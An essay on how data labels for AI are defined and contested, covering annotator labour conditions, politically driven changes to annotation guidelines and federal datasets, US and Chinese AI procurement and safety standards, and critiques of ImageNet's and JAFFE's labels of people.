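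A client overruled both Elisabeth and Gonzalo, but Elisabeth took the correction as information and Gonzalo took it as an imposition. Bourdieu's theory fits Elisabeth and Ali, who complied without being threatened. The idea of a dispositif, with its bans, scores and menus, fits Gonzalo better. Bourdieu's theory has a problem with evidence, though, because it treats an annotator's agreement as a sign that power has worked especially well. Annotators sometimes agree with a label because it is obviously right, as when they label a bus "bus", and their agreement doesn't necessarily show that they have absorbed the client's worldview.

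Miceli and colleagues allow for some of this. They write that they do not consider standard labels harmful in themselves, and they report that annotators found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer classes. But the two studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other, because both use fieldwork from 2019 at what appears to be the same Buenos Aires company. They report the same wage, use the same code names for several interviewees, and include some identical quotations from managers elsewhere.

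### A genealogy of annotation

In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask whose values the labels reflect. The title is a pun on Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*. Most of the researchers work for Google, a large buyer of annotation. They start from a problem in psychology, where most experiments have used people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies, yet psychologists drew conclusions about human beings in general.

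They trace the annotation platform back to the psychology laboratory. Once researchers had personal computers, they could give every participant the same artificial task and time the responses exactly, though a task like clicking on red squares has little in common with an everyday one like cooking dinner. Similarly, an annotation worker sees an item without its context, picks from a short list and moves on, and the developer generalises from these clicks to a much larger population. Computer scientists had once hired students to label data, but ImageNet's builders turned to the much larger crowd on Mechanical Turk and treated its workers as interchangeable.

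That change produced what Smart and colleagues call an inverse WEIRD effect. Workers in poorer countries now label pictures and text from rich countries, using categories also written there. Requesters tend to copy race and gender categories from censuses and identity cards. Some workers also try to guess the answer the requester prefers, so the resulting labels may not represent anybody's considered view.

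By Foucault's standards this is a thin genealogy. It has few of the drafts, quarrels and accidents a historian would look for in an archive, and Smart and colleagues say they are not providing a unified history. The parallel with psychology is still useful because it gives a reason to doubt labels even when everyone involved acted in good faith. A measurement made under artificial conditions on one group may not hold for another.

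Smart and colleagues also show how much labels depend on the wording of a task. A requester who asks "Does this statement offend you?" invites personal judgement. One who asks annotators to tick off features, such as an insult or a named social group, tries to exclude personal judgement. That requester can then apply a definition of hate that no annotator shares. Smart and colleagues cite an experiment by Maarten Sap and others on text that resembles Black American English, whose toxicity annotators tend to overrate. They report that the bias disappeared when the experimenters told annotators about the dialect. The requester's added line changed the labels, perhaps because annotators understood the text better or because they did not want to seem racist.

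Smart and colleagues go further at one point and say that ground truth in computer science does not exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. This is correct if "ground truth" means the labels that a project has adopted. It would be a version of the truth claim if it meant that no independent fact could make those labels wrong. They do not seem to believe that, since they also describe annotators who misjudge slang used among gay people and apply the wrong labels.

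### Experts, model graders and Appen

The market has changed since the fieldwork in Venezuela. As chatbots improve, developers need people who can judge answers in chemistry or law. In October 2025 the AFP journalist Daxia Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, reported that Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI, was offering specialists $30 to $50 an hour, while another subsidiary, Remotasks, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI told her that its rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. By December 2026 the gap had widened, at least in advertisements, as top rates rose. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed work in law, medicine and finance at $24 to $300 an hour.

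Expertise changes the relationship between annotator and requester. A company hires a biologist because it cannot judge the answers itself, so it can hardly define the biologist's accuracy as agreement with the company. The company still chooses the questions and the grading criteria, and some experts need the work too much to argue. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other jobs.

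In September 2025 GlobalLogic, a contractor that helped train Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people in the United States after several had complained about pay and conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, told Rojas that the companies "just want docile annotators". GlobalLogic declined to comment, and the timing alone does not prove that it dismissed them for complaining. Workers in rich countries also complain about how companies evaluate them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work.

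A company that uses a model to grade answers doesn't need threats to get its written criteria applied. Replacing human graders removes a source of inconsistency, but it also removes people who might object that the criteria make no sense. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), annotators who work alongside a language model sometimes adopt its labels when they would have chosen differently on their own. Smart and colleagues oppose automating annotation for reasons they describe as social and political rather than technical.

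Conditions for ordinary annotators have improved in places. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers, assessed the Philippine site of Appen, one of the largest labelling companies. The site employed about 1,400 data workers when the assessment began. Fairwork surveyed 129 of them, interviewed 14 and gave the company 4 points out of 10. Pay was around $278 a month, above the legal minimum, but Fairwork could not establish that it was enough to live on.

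Some projects at Appen required eight hours of "tool time", which stopped accumulating after two minutes without activity. One annotator said she and her colleagues moved each other's mouse so they could go to the toilet. When a client had no work, the company could send people home without pay and call it mandatory time off. Workers said managers answered complaints about workload with "The client is the client; they pay us."

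Fairwork also recorded 15 changes that Appen made during the assessment. The company set up a monthly forum for staff, stopped using a program that could monitor workers' screens, and added a procedure for appealing against quality audits to its code of conduct. The appeals matter most for labels, because an annotator at Appen can formally contest a finding that an answer was wrong, whereas Juan could not even ask Workerhub why it had expelled him. An audit presumably compares answers with the client's guide, though, so an appeal can establish that the worker followed the guide but will rarely change it.

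These reforms reach only part of the workforce. Appen claims more than a million workers, most of them remote freelancers, and *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists it among the platforms where people take on tasks as independent "work providers". Some workers are trying to organise across borders instead. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported in December on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect data workers worldwide and support them in labour disputes.

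### Defining a category and getting it wrong

This evidence strongly supports the selection claim. The instruction documents show whose categories went into the datasets, and the bans, scores and menus explain how those categories prevailed over the workers' own. Some requesters enforce agreement less strictly. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers chose the most prolific crowd workers for one early set of preference data and did not screen them for agreement. But like the stricter requesters, they wrote the task and decided what to do with the answers.

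These studies don't measure how often the labels are false. Miceli and Posada found their platform workers through online groups and personal referrals, which is a reasonable way to reach people whom the platforms keep hidden but can't produce rates. Neither of Miceli's teams checked a sample of finished labels against anything but the client's wishes. The requesters they interviewed said that outsourcing firms deliver better data than the cheaper platforms, but "better" here largely means closer to what the requester asked for, so this doesn't settle the question either.

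The link from hardship to labels needs a more direct test. A researcher could give the same 500 comments to two groups, one whose pay depends on matching the requester's answers and one paid regardless, and ask everyone privately what they think of each comment. If the first group submitted many more answers they did not believe, the difference would measure obedience. Existing evidence is less direct. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on ground truth, reports that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised data, but volunteers also tend to care about the subject. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats it as plausible that psychological strain affects preference labels, but claims no direct evidence that it does.

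Requesters are also entitled to define some categories as they please. A social media company told workers to mark posts as "building awareness" if they gave information about a brand or product, and to leave out posts mainly about the author's life. Miceli and Posada object that this builds the company's commercial interests into the data. They are right, but a company that wants to find advertisements has to describe them somehow, and the label misleads no one outside as long as it stays inside the product. Similarly, "pedestrian lying down" does no harm as an internal code if the car avoids everyone on the pavement.

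"Race" and "hate speech" are different, because people used these words long before any requester defined them, and a platform that removes posts for hate speech relies on the term's ordinary meaning. Miceli and Posada call the meme with the oven a clear example of antisemitism, which they could not say if the requester's instruction had settled what the image was. Even the street guide, where the requester had full control of the labels, needed correcting because there were people lying on pavements and no label for them.

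## Do labels change when political power changes?

Requesters sometimes revise a label scheme because it does not fit the facts, as with the street guide. If the selection claim is right, definitions should also change when the facts stay the same but different people take charge. Donald Trump's return to the US presidency in January 2025 is a chance to test this. His administration opposes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, so definitions that follow power should move away from DEI.

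The timing of a label change is by itself weak evidence of political influence, because companies and agencies constantly revise definitions, sometimes to correct a real bias. Researchers also need to know who made the change, on what authority and for what stated reason, and whether a model's answers changed afterwards.

### Apple's instructions to annotators

In September 2025 Politico compared the 2024 and March 2025 versions of the guidelines for annotators who rate answers from Apple's AI models. The older version classed "intolerance" as harmful. MobileSyrup (2025) quotes its definition, which covered "discrimination, prejudice, and bigotry" and mentioned "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". The newer version left out this definition and a reference to systemic racism. It still classed discrimination as harmful, but now described diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as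 a "controversial" subject.

According to 9to5Mac, the March version also added DEI policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to the list of sensitive topics, which already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. The guidelines gave annotators more detail on handling questions about Trump but did not change how the model should ultimately treat him. Particle News adds that Apple told annotators to treat questions about its own executives and reputation as sensitive.

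Suppose a user asks whether a firm should have a diversity programme, and the model answers that only a bigot would oppose one. An annotator using the old definition, which linked intolerance to a reluctance to embrace diversity, might let this pass. Under the new definition, the same annotator would probably mark the answer down for taking a side. Calling a topic controversial reopens a question that the old one had partly settled, though it does not make either side wrong.

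Apple and its contractor Transperfect both denied any change of policy. Transperfect said it routinely updated the guidelines and had done so more than 70 times in a year. At that rate, about 13 updates would have fallen between Trump's inauguration and the end of March, whoever had won the election. An update soon after he took office was therefore almost certain, so only its content can count as evidence. The frequent updates also make the deletion hard to date, and someone may have removed the passage on intolerance before Trump took office.

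AppleInsider concluded that Apple was keeping its list of topics up to date. That explains Gaza and Kashmir well, but it explains the deletion less well, because intolerance was still a current topic. Apple may have found the old definition one-sided. A person can oppose diversity programmes without being a bigot, which the old wording made easy to forget.

Apple had a motive to please the president. In *Trump puts pressure on Apple to scrap DEI efforts*, Nolan (2025) reported in February that Trump had publicly urged Apple to drop its diversity policies after shareholders voted in favour of them. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had already said that the company's approach might change with the law. But this dispute was about how Apple treats its staff, and no published document connects it to the guidelines. Trump's order on AI came in July, so it cannot have caused a change in March.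 Apple acted on its own authority as the client, and annotators who depend on a client for their income will usually apply whichever version of the guidelines is current. Politico compared the documents but did not test the model's answers before and after the change.

### "Gender" becomes "sex"

The evidence is stronger for a set of changes that US agencies made to their own data. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a study in The Lancet, compared federal health datasets with archived copies. Its first example, reprinted by the research blog beSpacific in *Government health datasets were altered without documentation*, is a dataset on veterans' use of health care. The Department of Veterans Affairs published it in 2022 and left it unchanged until 5 March 2025, when someone renamed its "gender" column "sex" and made the same replacement in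 the title and description. The log for recording such changes was still empty on 1 May.

*July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data, quotes the finding that agencies had substantially altered 114 of 232 datasets. In 106 of those, they had replaced "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 carried any note of the change. The altered datasets included figures on smoking, stroke deaths and nutrition.

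On his first day in office, Trump had signed an order to restore "biological truth" in federal agencies and to recognise two sexes, as Euronews (2025) reported. The agencies have not explained their edits, but Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that they were complying with a presidential instruction to remove messages promoting "gender ideology". This inference is much safer than the one in Apple's case, because the veterans' dataset had no history of frequent updates and a discovery about smokers or stroke patients would not lead several agencies to replace the same word within weeks. Freilich told The Journalist's Resource that the lack of transparency was a particular concern.

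Renaming a column does not change what people were asked. If a survey asked respondents for their gender, a transgender woman may have answered "female". Renaming the column "sex" turns her answer into a statement about her sex that she never made. But if a clinic recorded patients' sex and an analyst later labelled the column "gender", changing the label to "sex" corrects the analyst's mistake. Some of the 106 replacements may therefore have made the data more accurate and others less. The original questionnaires would show which, regardless of the president's views.

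Nobody appears to have measured an effect on a model. If the agencies changed only the column's heading, a model trained on it would make the same predictions, because training uses the entries, not the heading. The harm would come later, for instance if a hospital used the column to decide whom to invite for cervical screening. A developer who downloaded the data in April 2025 would not have learned of the renaming from the change log.

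Trump's authority also had limits. After agencies removed some health data from their websites, a court order led them to restore most of it.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Federal agencies may now buy large language models, the kind behind chatbots, only if developers have built them according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

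The order's account of DEI covers different things, including the suppression of facts about race or sex, which almost anyone would consider a failure. Trump's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Those pictures were historically wrong, and they are the best reason to see the order as correcting an earlier bias.

But the same list includes "incorporation of concepts" such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, and using a concept does not make a statement false. Researchers can test whether employers treat applicants differently by sending out identical CVs under different names, and a model summarising the results may have to use the concept of unconscious bias to explain them. An official applying the first principle would want the summary to be accurate, while one applying the second strictly might object to its vocabulary,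 and the evidence about employers cannot show which of them is reading the order correctly.

Trump relied on the government's power as a customer. He wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, but that it had a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The White House published an AI action plan the same day. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plan called for removing references to DEI, climate change and misinformation from federal AI safety guidelines.

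### Five wordings in fifteen months

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out how agencies should apply the order to contracts. It restated both principles but left out "such as DEI". It directs agencies to ask suppliers for their usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and the results of bias tests. The memo sets no pass mark and does not define "dogma". It expires after two years unless the office renews it.

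The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, restored "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma in its draft contract clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft also omitted the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. It would let GSA test models with its own benchmarks and keep them secret.

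Companies objected, and GSA published a second draft in June. It dropped the reference to DEI but kept the two principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Before ending a contract, the government would now have to tell a supplier what was wrong and allow time to fix it. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that were still unhappy.

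The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other civil-liberties organisations argued that nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity" or "ideological neutrality". If an administration left these terms undefined and used its own tests, it could fail any model it disliked, and developers might change their models to suit it.

A separate dispute suggests this worry is reasonable. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Trump called the AI company Anthropic "woke" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. For a time, he barred agencies from using them. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a security threat. The dispute was over permitted uses of the models and had little to do with slanted answers.

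GSA's next version took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly gone, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that John Tenaglia, the official in charge, told them compliance was mandatory.

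The same president held office throughout these changes, so the selection claim needs some care here. A supporter could reply that companies have power too, since the government needs their models. That may well be true, but if every influence counts as power, no case could count against the claim. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models give probabilistic answers and so cannot be perfectly accurate. This argument is correct whoever makes it, and GSA may have accepted it because it is correct. GSA also removed much of the wording that EPIC's coalition opposed, although the coalition had no models to withhold.

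### China's rules for annotators

China's rules show how closely a state can specify labels, but not whether labels change when power does, because its government did not change hands in this period. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks in training data and model output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of violence, and harm to the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, and most of the rest concern business ethics or other people's rights.

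The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies must train annotators in the relevant laws as well as the labelling rules, and only those who pass an assessment may work. One person applies the label and another reviews it. The instructions for safety labels should cover all 31 risks. The company then samples the model's answers and calculates a pass rate, which must be at least 90%:

pass rate = sampled answers containing none of the 31 risks ÷ all sampled answers

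Companies also need at least 500 test questions that the model must not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics.

The same two bodies wrote a companion standard on annotation. Their draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), gives an arbitrator the final decision when annotators disagree. At least 30% of the examples used for fine-tuning (further training on selected answers) must concern safety. If more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch break the rules, the company must discard the whole batch. In one ordinary sample question, a user asks how to run a red light safely. The preferred answer is to stop, and the bad one recommends avoiding the cameras. The final version, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025),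 came into force on the same day as the basic requirements and may differ in some of these details.

Both are formally recommended standards, though officials can use the basic requirements when they register and test services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translations, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so hard. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies helped draft the basic requirements.

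An annotator can follow the safety rules without calling a statement false. An accurate report of a food scandal can still harm the national image, and an annotator who labels it unsafe is only applying a rule about what a model may say. The section on accuracy is more troubling because it tells companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and the mainstream can be mistaken. No other document considered here comes as close to supporting the truth claim, but this one does not fully support it because it also appeals to science. The standard describes in detail how to test a model but contains no results, so it does not show how much the rules have changed what Chinese models say.

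### Testing for neutrality

Trump promised to buy only AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". The Chinese standard calls for authentic, accurate and objective data from annotators. Apple defended its guidelines by pointing to its published principles for responsible AI. Each side calls its own definition fair, so that claim does not help anyone choose between them.

American developers have some room to define neutrality themselves. Under Trump's order, a supplier can meet the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, its specifications for the model's behaviour or its own evaluations. The agency then learns which judgments the developer has made, and the developer does not have to claim that it made none.

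The Office of Management and Budget suggests, as one evaluation, giving a model pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for higher immigration and then for lower immigration, and compare the answers' length, quality and number of warnings. This works well when the dispute is about what a country should do, but badly for a pair such as "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism", because a model that treated both alike would mislead its users. The tester must therefore decide beforehand which questions have a factual answer. That decision can itself become political, since vaccines were among the topics that Apple added to its sensitive list.

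The Washington Post tested chatbots on about 29 sensitive topics in 2026. According to 商傳媒, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time, presented both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a purely right-leaning answer. By this measure, the order had not made leading models neutral a year after Trump signed it. But without results for the same questions from before July 2025, nobody can tell whether the models had moved to the right, to the left or not at all.

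The scores also depend on how testers decide which arguments are left-leaning. Suppose a model answers that human activity is warming the climate. A tester who sorts answers by which party usually makes the point would label this answer left-leaning, while a tester who sorts by evidence would label it accurate. Both labels can be correct, but a developer who trained the model to avoid such answers because they were labeled left-leaning would make it less accurate.

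To show that a revision corrects a bias, its supporters need a standard other than the authority of whoever ordered it. Pictures of popes can be checked against the historical record, and a column headed "sex" can be checked against the original questionnaire. No such document exists for Apple's deleted definition of intolerance, and the dispute is partly about what people ought to tolerate.

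## Do labels for people describe them or help to make them?

Veterans did not change when the Department of Veterans Affairs renamed a column in its data from "gender" to "sex", but a label sometimes does change the person it describes. A pupil who hears that she is likely to drop out of school may give up or work harder, and her teachers may start to treat her differently. The claim that labels help to make people is about changes like these. To test it, a researcher has to separate what a label got right about someone from what it caused. Even working out what it got right can be hard, as the photographs of people in ImageNet show.

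### How nouns became labels for people

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed at Princeton University in the 1980s. WordNet groups words that share a meaning and arranges them in a tree, so that a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. According to *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), a team at Princeton had wanted to find a picture for every word, but the task was too large. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li arrived there in 2007 and took over the idea and the name. One branch of the tree contains words for people, so ImageNet got its categories for people the same way it got its categories for chairs.

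Li's team entered each noun into several search engines and collected the resulting pictures. Only about one in ten showed the right thing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each noun with its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. If enough workers chose a picture, it went into the dataset. The full dataset has about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 are for people.

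This procedure works well for chairs, but it didn't require anyone to ask whether a photograph can show that someone is a "philanthropist". In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), including Li, explain why such categories filled up anyway. Workers tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains something, and with so many candidates, a few pictures will pass even a strict vote. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures, so a search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume, and workers accept them.

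### What "Excavating AI" showed

In September 2019, *Excavating AI*, by the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, described some of the resulting labels in ImageNet. A woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob", a child in sunglasses a "failure, loser", and a young man drinking beer an "alcoholic". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, though a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. Crawford and Paglen compared this labelling to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from people's features.

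Crawford and Paglen also trained a model, ImageNet Roulette, on the person categories alone and let the public upload photographs to it. Hanna and colleagues report that it labelled a Guardian journalist with an ethnic slur. The model had to choose one of ImageNet's person categories for each face, so some of its labels were bound to be absurd or cruel, and Crawford and Paglen wanted people to see them. Roulette was good evidence of what the dataset contained but weaker evidence of harm from systems in use, because most research relied on the 1,000 categories of an annual competition, which included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

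Crawford and Paglen conclude that datasets are "political interventions" with "the power to shape the world in their own images". Their examples support the claim that datasets are political, since somebody chose these categories and could have chosen others. The claim that datasets shape the world is a version of the idea that labels help to make people, but the essay doesn't describe anyone who changed because of an ImageNet label. Most of the people in the photographs didn't know they were in the dataset.

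The essay comes closer to the truth claim when it discusses the painter René Magritte, who captioned a picture of a pipe "This is not a pipe". It attributes to him the view that an image's meaning can be shaped by "whoever has the power to say what a particular image means". That may be true of a painting, but the woman on the plane is a snob only if she looks down on people, and neither the picture nor the vote of the workers who labelled it can settle whether she does.

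### Offensive labels and invisible ones

ImageNet's creators had taken the pictures of people offline in January 2019, eight months before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused that decision. When they built the dataset, they had removed the words marked as offensive in WordNet, but many other offensive words remained. WIRED (2019) reported that they acknowledged that their early quality control had failed.

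Yang and colleagues then applied two filters. First, twelve graduate students marked a category as unsafe if it was a slur or an obscenity, or if it might offend when misapplied, as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" might. Second, crowd workers rated how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues recommended against training models on categories that scored below 4.

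| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All categories of people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both filters | 158 | 133,697 |

Neither filter checks whether a label is true of the person in the picture. A child labelled "orphan" may well be one, but the label is removed because a stranger should not be guessing. The second filter is closer to a test of evidence, but as Yang and colleagues themselves point out, a word can bring a picture to mind even when a picture can't show that the word applies. "Daughter" got the highest possible score, perhaps because some of the raters have daughters.

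They also trained a neural network on 143 of the safe categories, and it gave the right label for 55.9% of the test pictures. One category was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. No photographs of such people exist, so the search engines had supplied pictures of old artefacts, and some workers had accepted them without reading the definition. The network learned this category's labels well, getting 89% right, but many of those labels did not describe a person.

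Crawford and Paglen welcomed the clean-up but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problems (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Luccioni and Crawford (2024) later found, in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, that the version released in 2021 kept only the 158 categories, but that 25,593 pictures from deleted categories had survived under other labels. Some had moved from "lover" to "bosom". The category "rapper" contained only Black men.

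Few developers had switched to the new version. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 models and found one that used it. Most of the 65 were older than the release, so a fairer figure is one in 20. The others relied on the 2011 version or on copies that Google and Microsoft had made for themselves. ImageNet's creators could change the official labels but could not make anyone else adopt them.

Luccioni and Crawford reject all labelling of identity from pictures, which they call "automated essentialism". Their objection is strongest for words like "stranger", which describe a relationship that a photograph can't show, and weaker for "gymnast" when the picture shows someone on a balance beam. Yang and colleagues suggest a possible compromise, replacing "basketball player" with "person interacting with a basketball". That label describes what is happening in the picture without assigning the person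 an identity.

### A genealogy, and a disputed example

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed studying datasets with Foucault's method of genealogy. They compare an established dataset to infrastructure such as roads or pipes, because people build on it every day and stop noticing it or the decisions behind it. They want historians of datasets to ask how the developers justified their choices, under what circumstances they worked, how a dataset became an authority, and which habits now govern data collection.

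Li found WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, because she happened to move to Princeton, and Mechanical Turk had opened only two years earlier. If she had taken a different job, ImageNet might have had a different list of labels for people. But "apple" came from the same database as "snob", and it is a good label for a picture of an apple. A genealogy can show that a category might not have existed, but someone still has to check whether the category fits what it labels.

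Denton and colleagues say that Crawford and Paglen's essay inspired much of their work. The essay's main example of how a dataset is put together is JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), a set of photographs. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was intended to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her "true emotional state". Lyons, who helped make JAFFE, says in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) that both statements are false. Lyons gives a fuller reply in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), which goes through the essay's account line by line.

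Michael Lyons and two colleagues made JAFFE in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of vision with the way people perceive faces. Ten women posed six expressions and a neutral face. Sixty other women then rated the pictures for all six expressions on five-point scales. The researchers did not train a model. According to a file that comes with the pictures, expressions are always mixed, and each label records the expression the researchers asked for.

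The same label can therefore be right or wrong depending on the question. "Fear" is correct if it means that researchers asked the woman to pose fear. It is a poor report of what observers saw, because they rated fear highest in only 25% of the fear pictures and often saw surprise or disgust instead. Neither the instruction nor the ratings establish what she felt. Ratings can also differ by culture. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans saw anger in one of the anger poses.

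Lyons is right about where JAFFE came from and what it was for, and Crawford and Paglen could have learned both from its documentation. Their criticism applies much better to some of its later users. JAFFE became a popular benchmark, and Lyons himself doubts that many of the engineers who use it have thought much about the psychology of emotion. The first of these engineers, a computer vision researcher who worked with him, compared a neural network with the human raters and concluded that the network had done better. Lyons objected that the network had been trained on the pose labels, while the raters had never seen them.

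Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard. They criticised ImageNet for using people's photographs without consent, then showed more than a hundred JAFFE pictures at an exhibition in Milan without asking the women in them. Lyons reported in 2021 that the journal AI & Society had removed its reprint of the essay from its website. The journal has also published a correction by Crawford and Paglen.

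### Looping effects

The people in ImageNet could hardly react to labels they had never seen. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who drew on Foucault, studied what happens when people know how experts classify them. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he calls such people "moving targets because our investigations interact with them, and change them". They are then no longer quite the kind of people the experts first described. Hacking calls this the looping effect. According to Allen (2021), belonging to a kind changes its members or their surroundings, these changes alter the kind, and the process starts again.

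Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. According to Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, clinicians had identified hundreds or thousands of patients by the late 1980s, and some observers thought the 1976 film *Sybil* had sped up the spread. In Hacking's account, unhappy people learned from doctors, books and television what someone with several personalities was like. Some came to understand and present themselves that way, which gave doctors new symptoms to describe. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and changed its definition, and recorded cases fell sharply.

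A rise in diagnoses has other possible causes. Doctors may have got better at spotting a condition they used to miss, or they may have changed some patients' diagnoses from one condition to another. Neither would be looping, because the patients would not have changed. The fall after 1994 could also have causes other than looping. To show looping, a historian needs evidence that symptoms changed after patients learned about the diagnosis. Hacking looked for this evidence in case histories, which can make looping plausible but cannot measure how common it was.

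People can also push back against a classification, as gay activists did before American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. Hacking writes in *Kinds of People* (2007) that the effects on people "in turn change the classifications". A dataset can interrupt this change in the classifications. Smart and colleagues warn that annotation may fix in place social categories that are still changing. A doctor can revise a diagnosis after meeting new patients, but a model trained on the 2011 version of ImageNet still uses words that WordNet's editors chose in the last century.

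### Causing a category and constituting one

"Socially constructed" can mean at least two things, which the philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguished in *Ontology and Social Construction* (1995). Something is causally constructed if social factors help to produce or shape it. It is constitutively constructed if nobody can define it without mentioning social factors. A coal miner's lung disease is causally constructed, because working conditions produced it, but a doctor can define the disease without mentioning mines or employers. Being a landlord is constitutively constructed, because nobody could be one without property and rent.

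ImageNet's category "debtor" is constitutively social, since a debtor is someone who owes something to someone else. The debt is real, and a worker who labels a man's picture "debtor" does not create it. Whether he owes anything is easy to check, but the evidence is in a contract rather than a photograph.

The labels "assistant professor" and "associate professor" come closer to what the truth claim describes, because authority does settle whether they are correct. A university makes someone an associate professor by appointing her, and no deeper fact about her has to match. But the authority belongs to the university, so an annotator who gives her the wrong title is mistaken, however many other annotators agree. The university's authority also covers only her title, since appointing her doesn't make her a good teacher.

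The claim that labels help to make people requires causal construction. If a school places a pupil in a lower class because of a test score, and she learns less there because of the placement, the school has helped to cause her later results. Those results are still real, and Haslanger holds that constructed kinds are real too. On her account, races and genders are social positions that some people occupy, so a critic can describe them accurately and also want to change them.

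### The realist reply

Hacking contrasted kinds of people with kinds such as quarks, which are unaffected by what physicists call them. Many realists accept the contrast but deny that it makes kinds of people any less real. On the philosopher Richard Boyd's popular account, a kind is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species fit this description even though they evolve and their members vary. A kind of people could fit it too, with the label as part of the mechanism.

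Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Interactive Kinds* (2010), adds that feedback also occurs in other animals. People bred the animals they classified as tame, and their descendants became tamer. Dogs are still real, and biologists can still make true statements about them. Allen thinks human cases still differ from non-human ones. A person may act in a certain way because she thinks of herself as a certain kind of person, while a dog can become tame without any concept of tameness.

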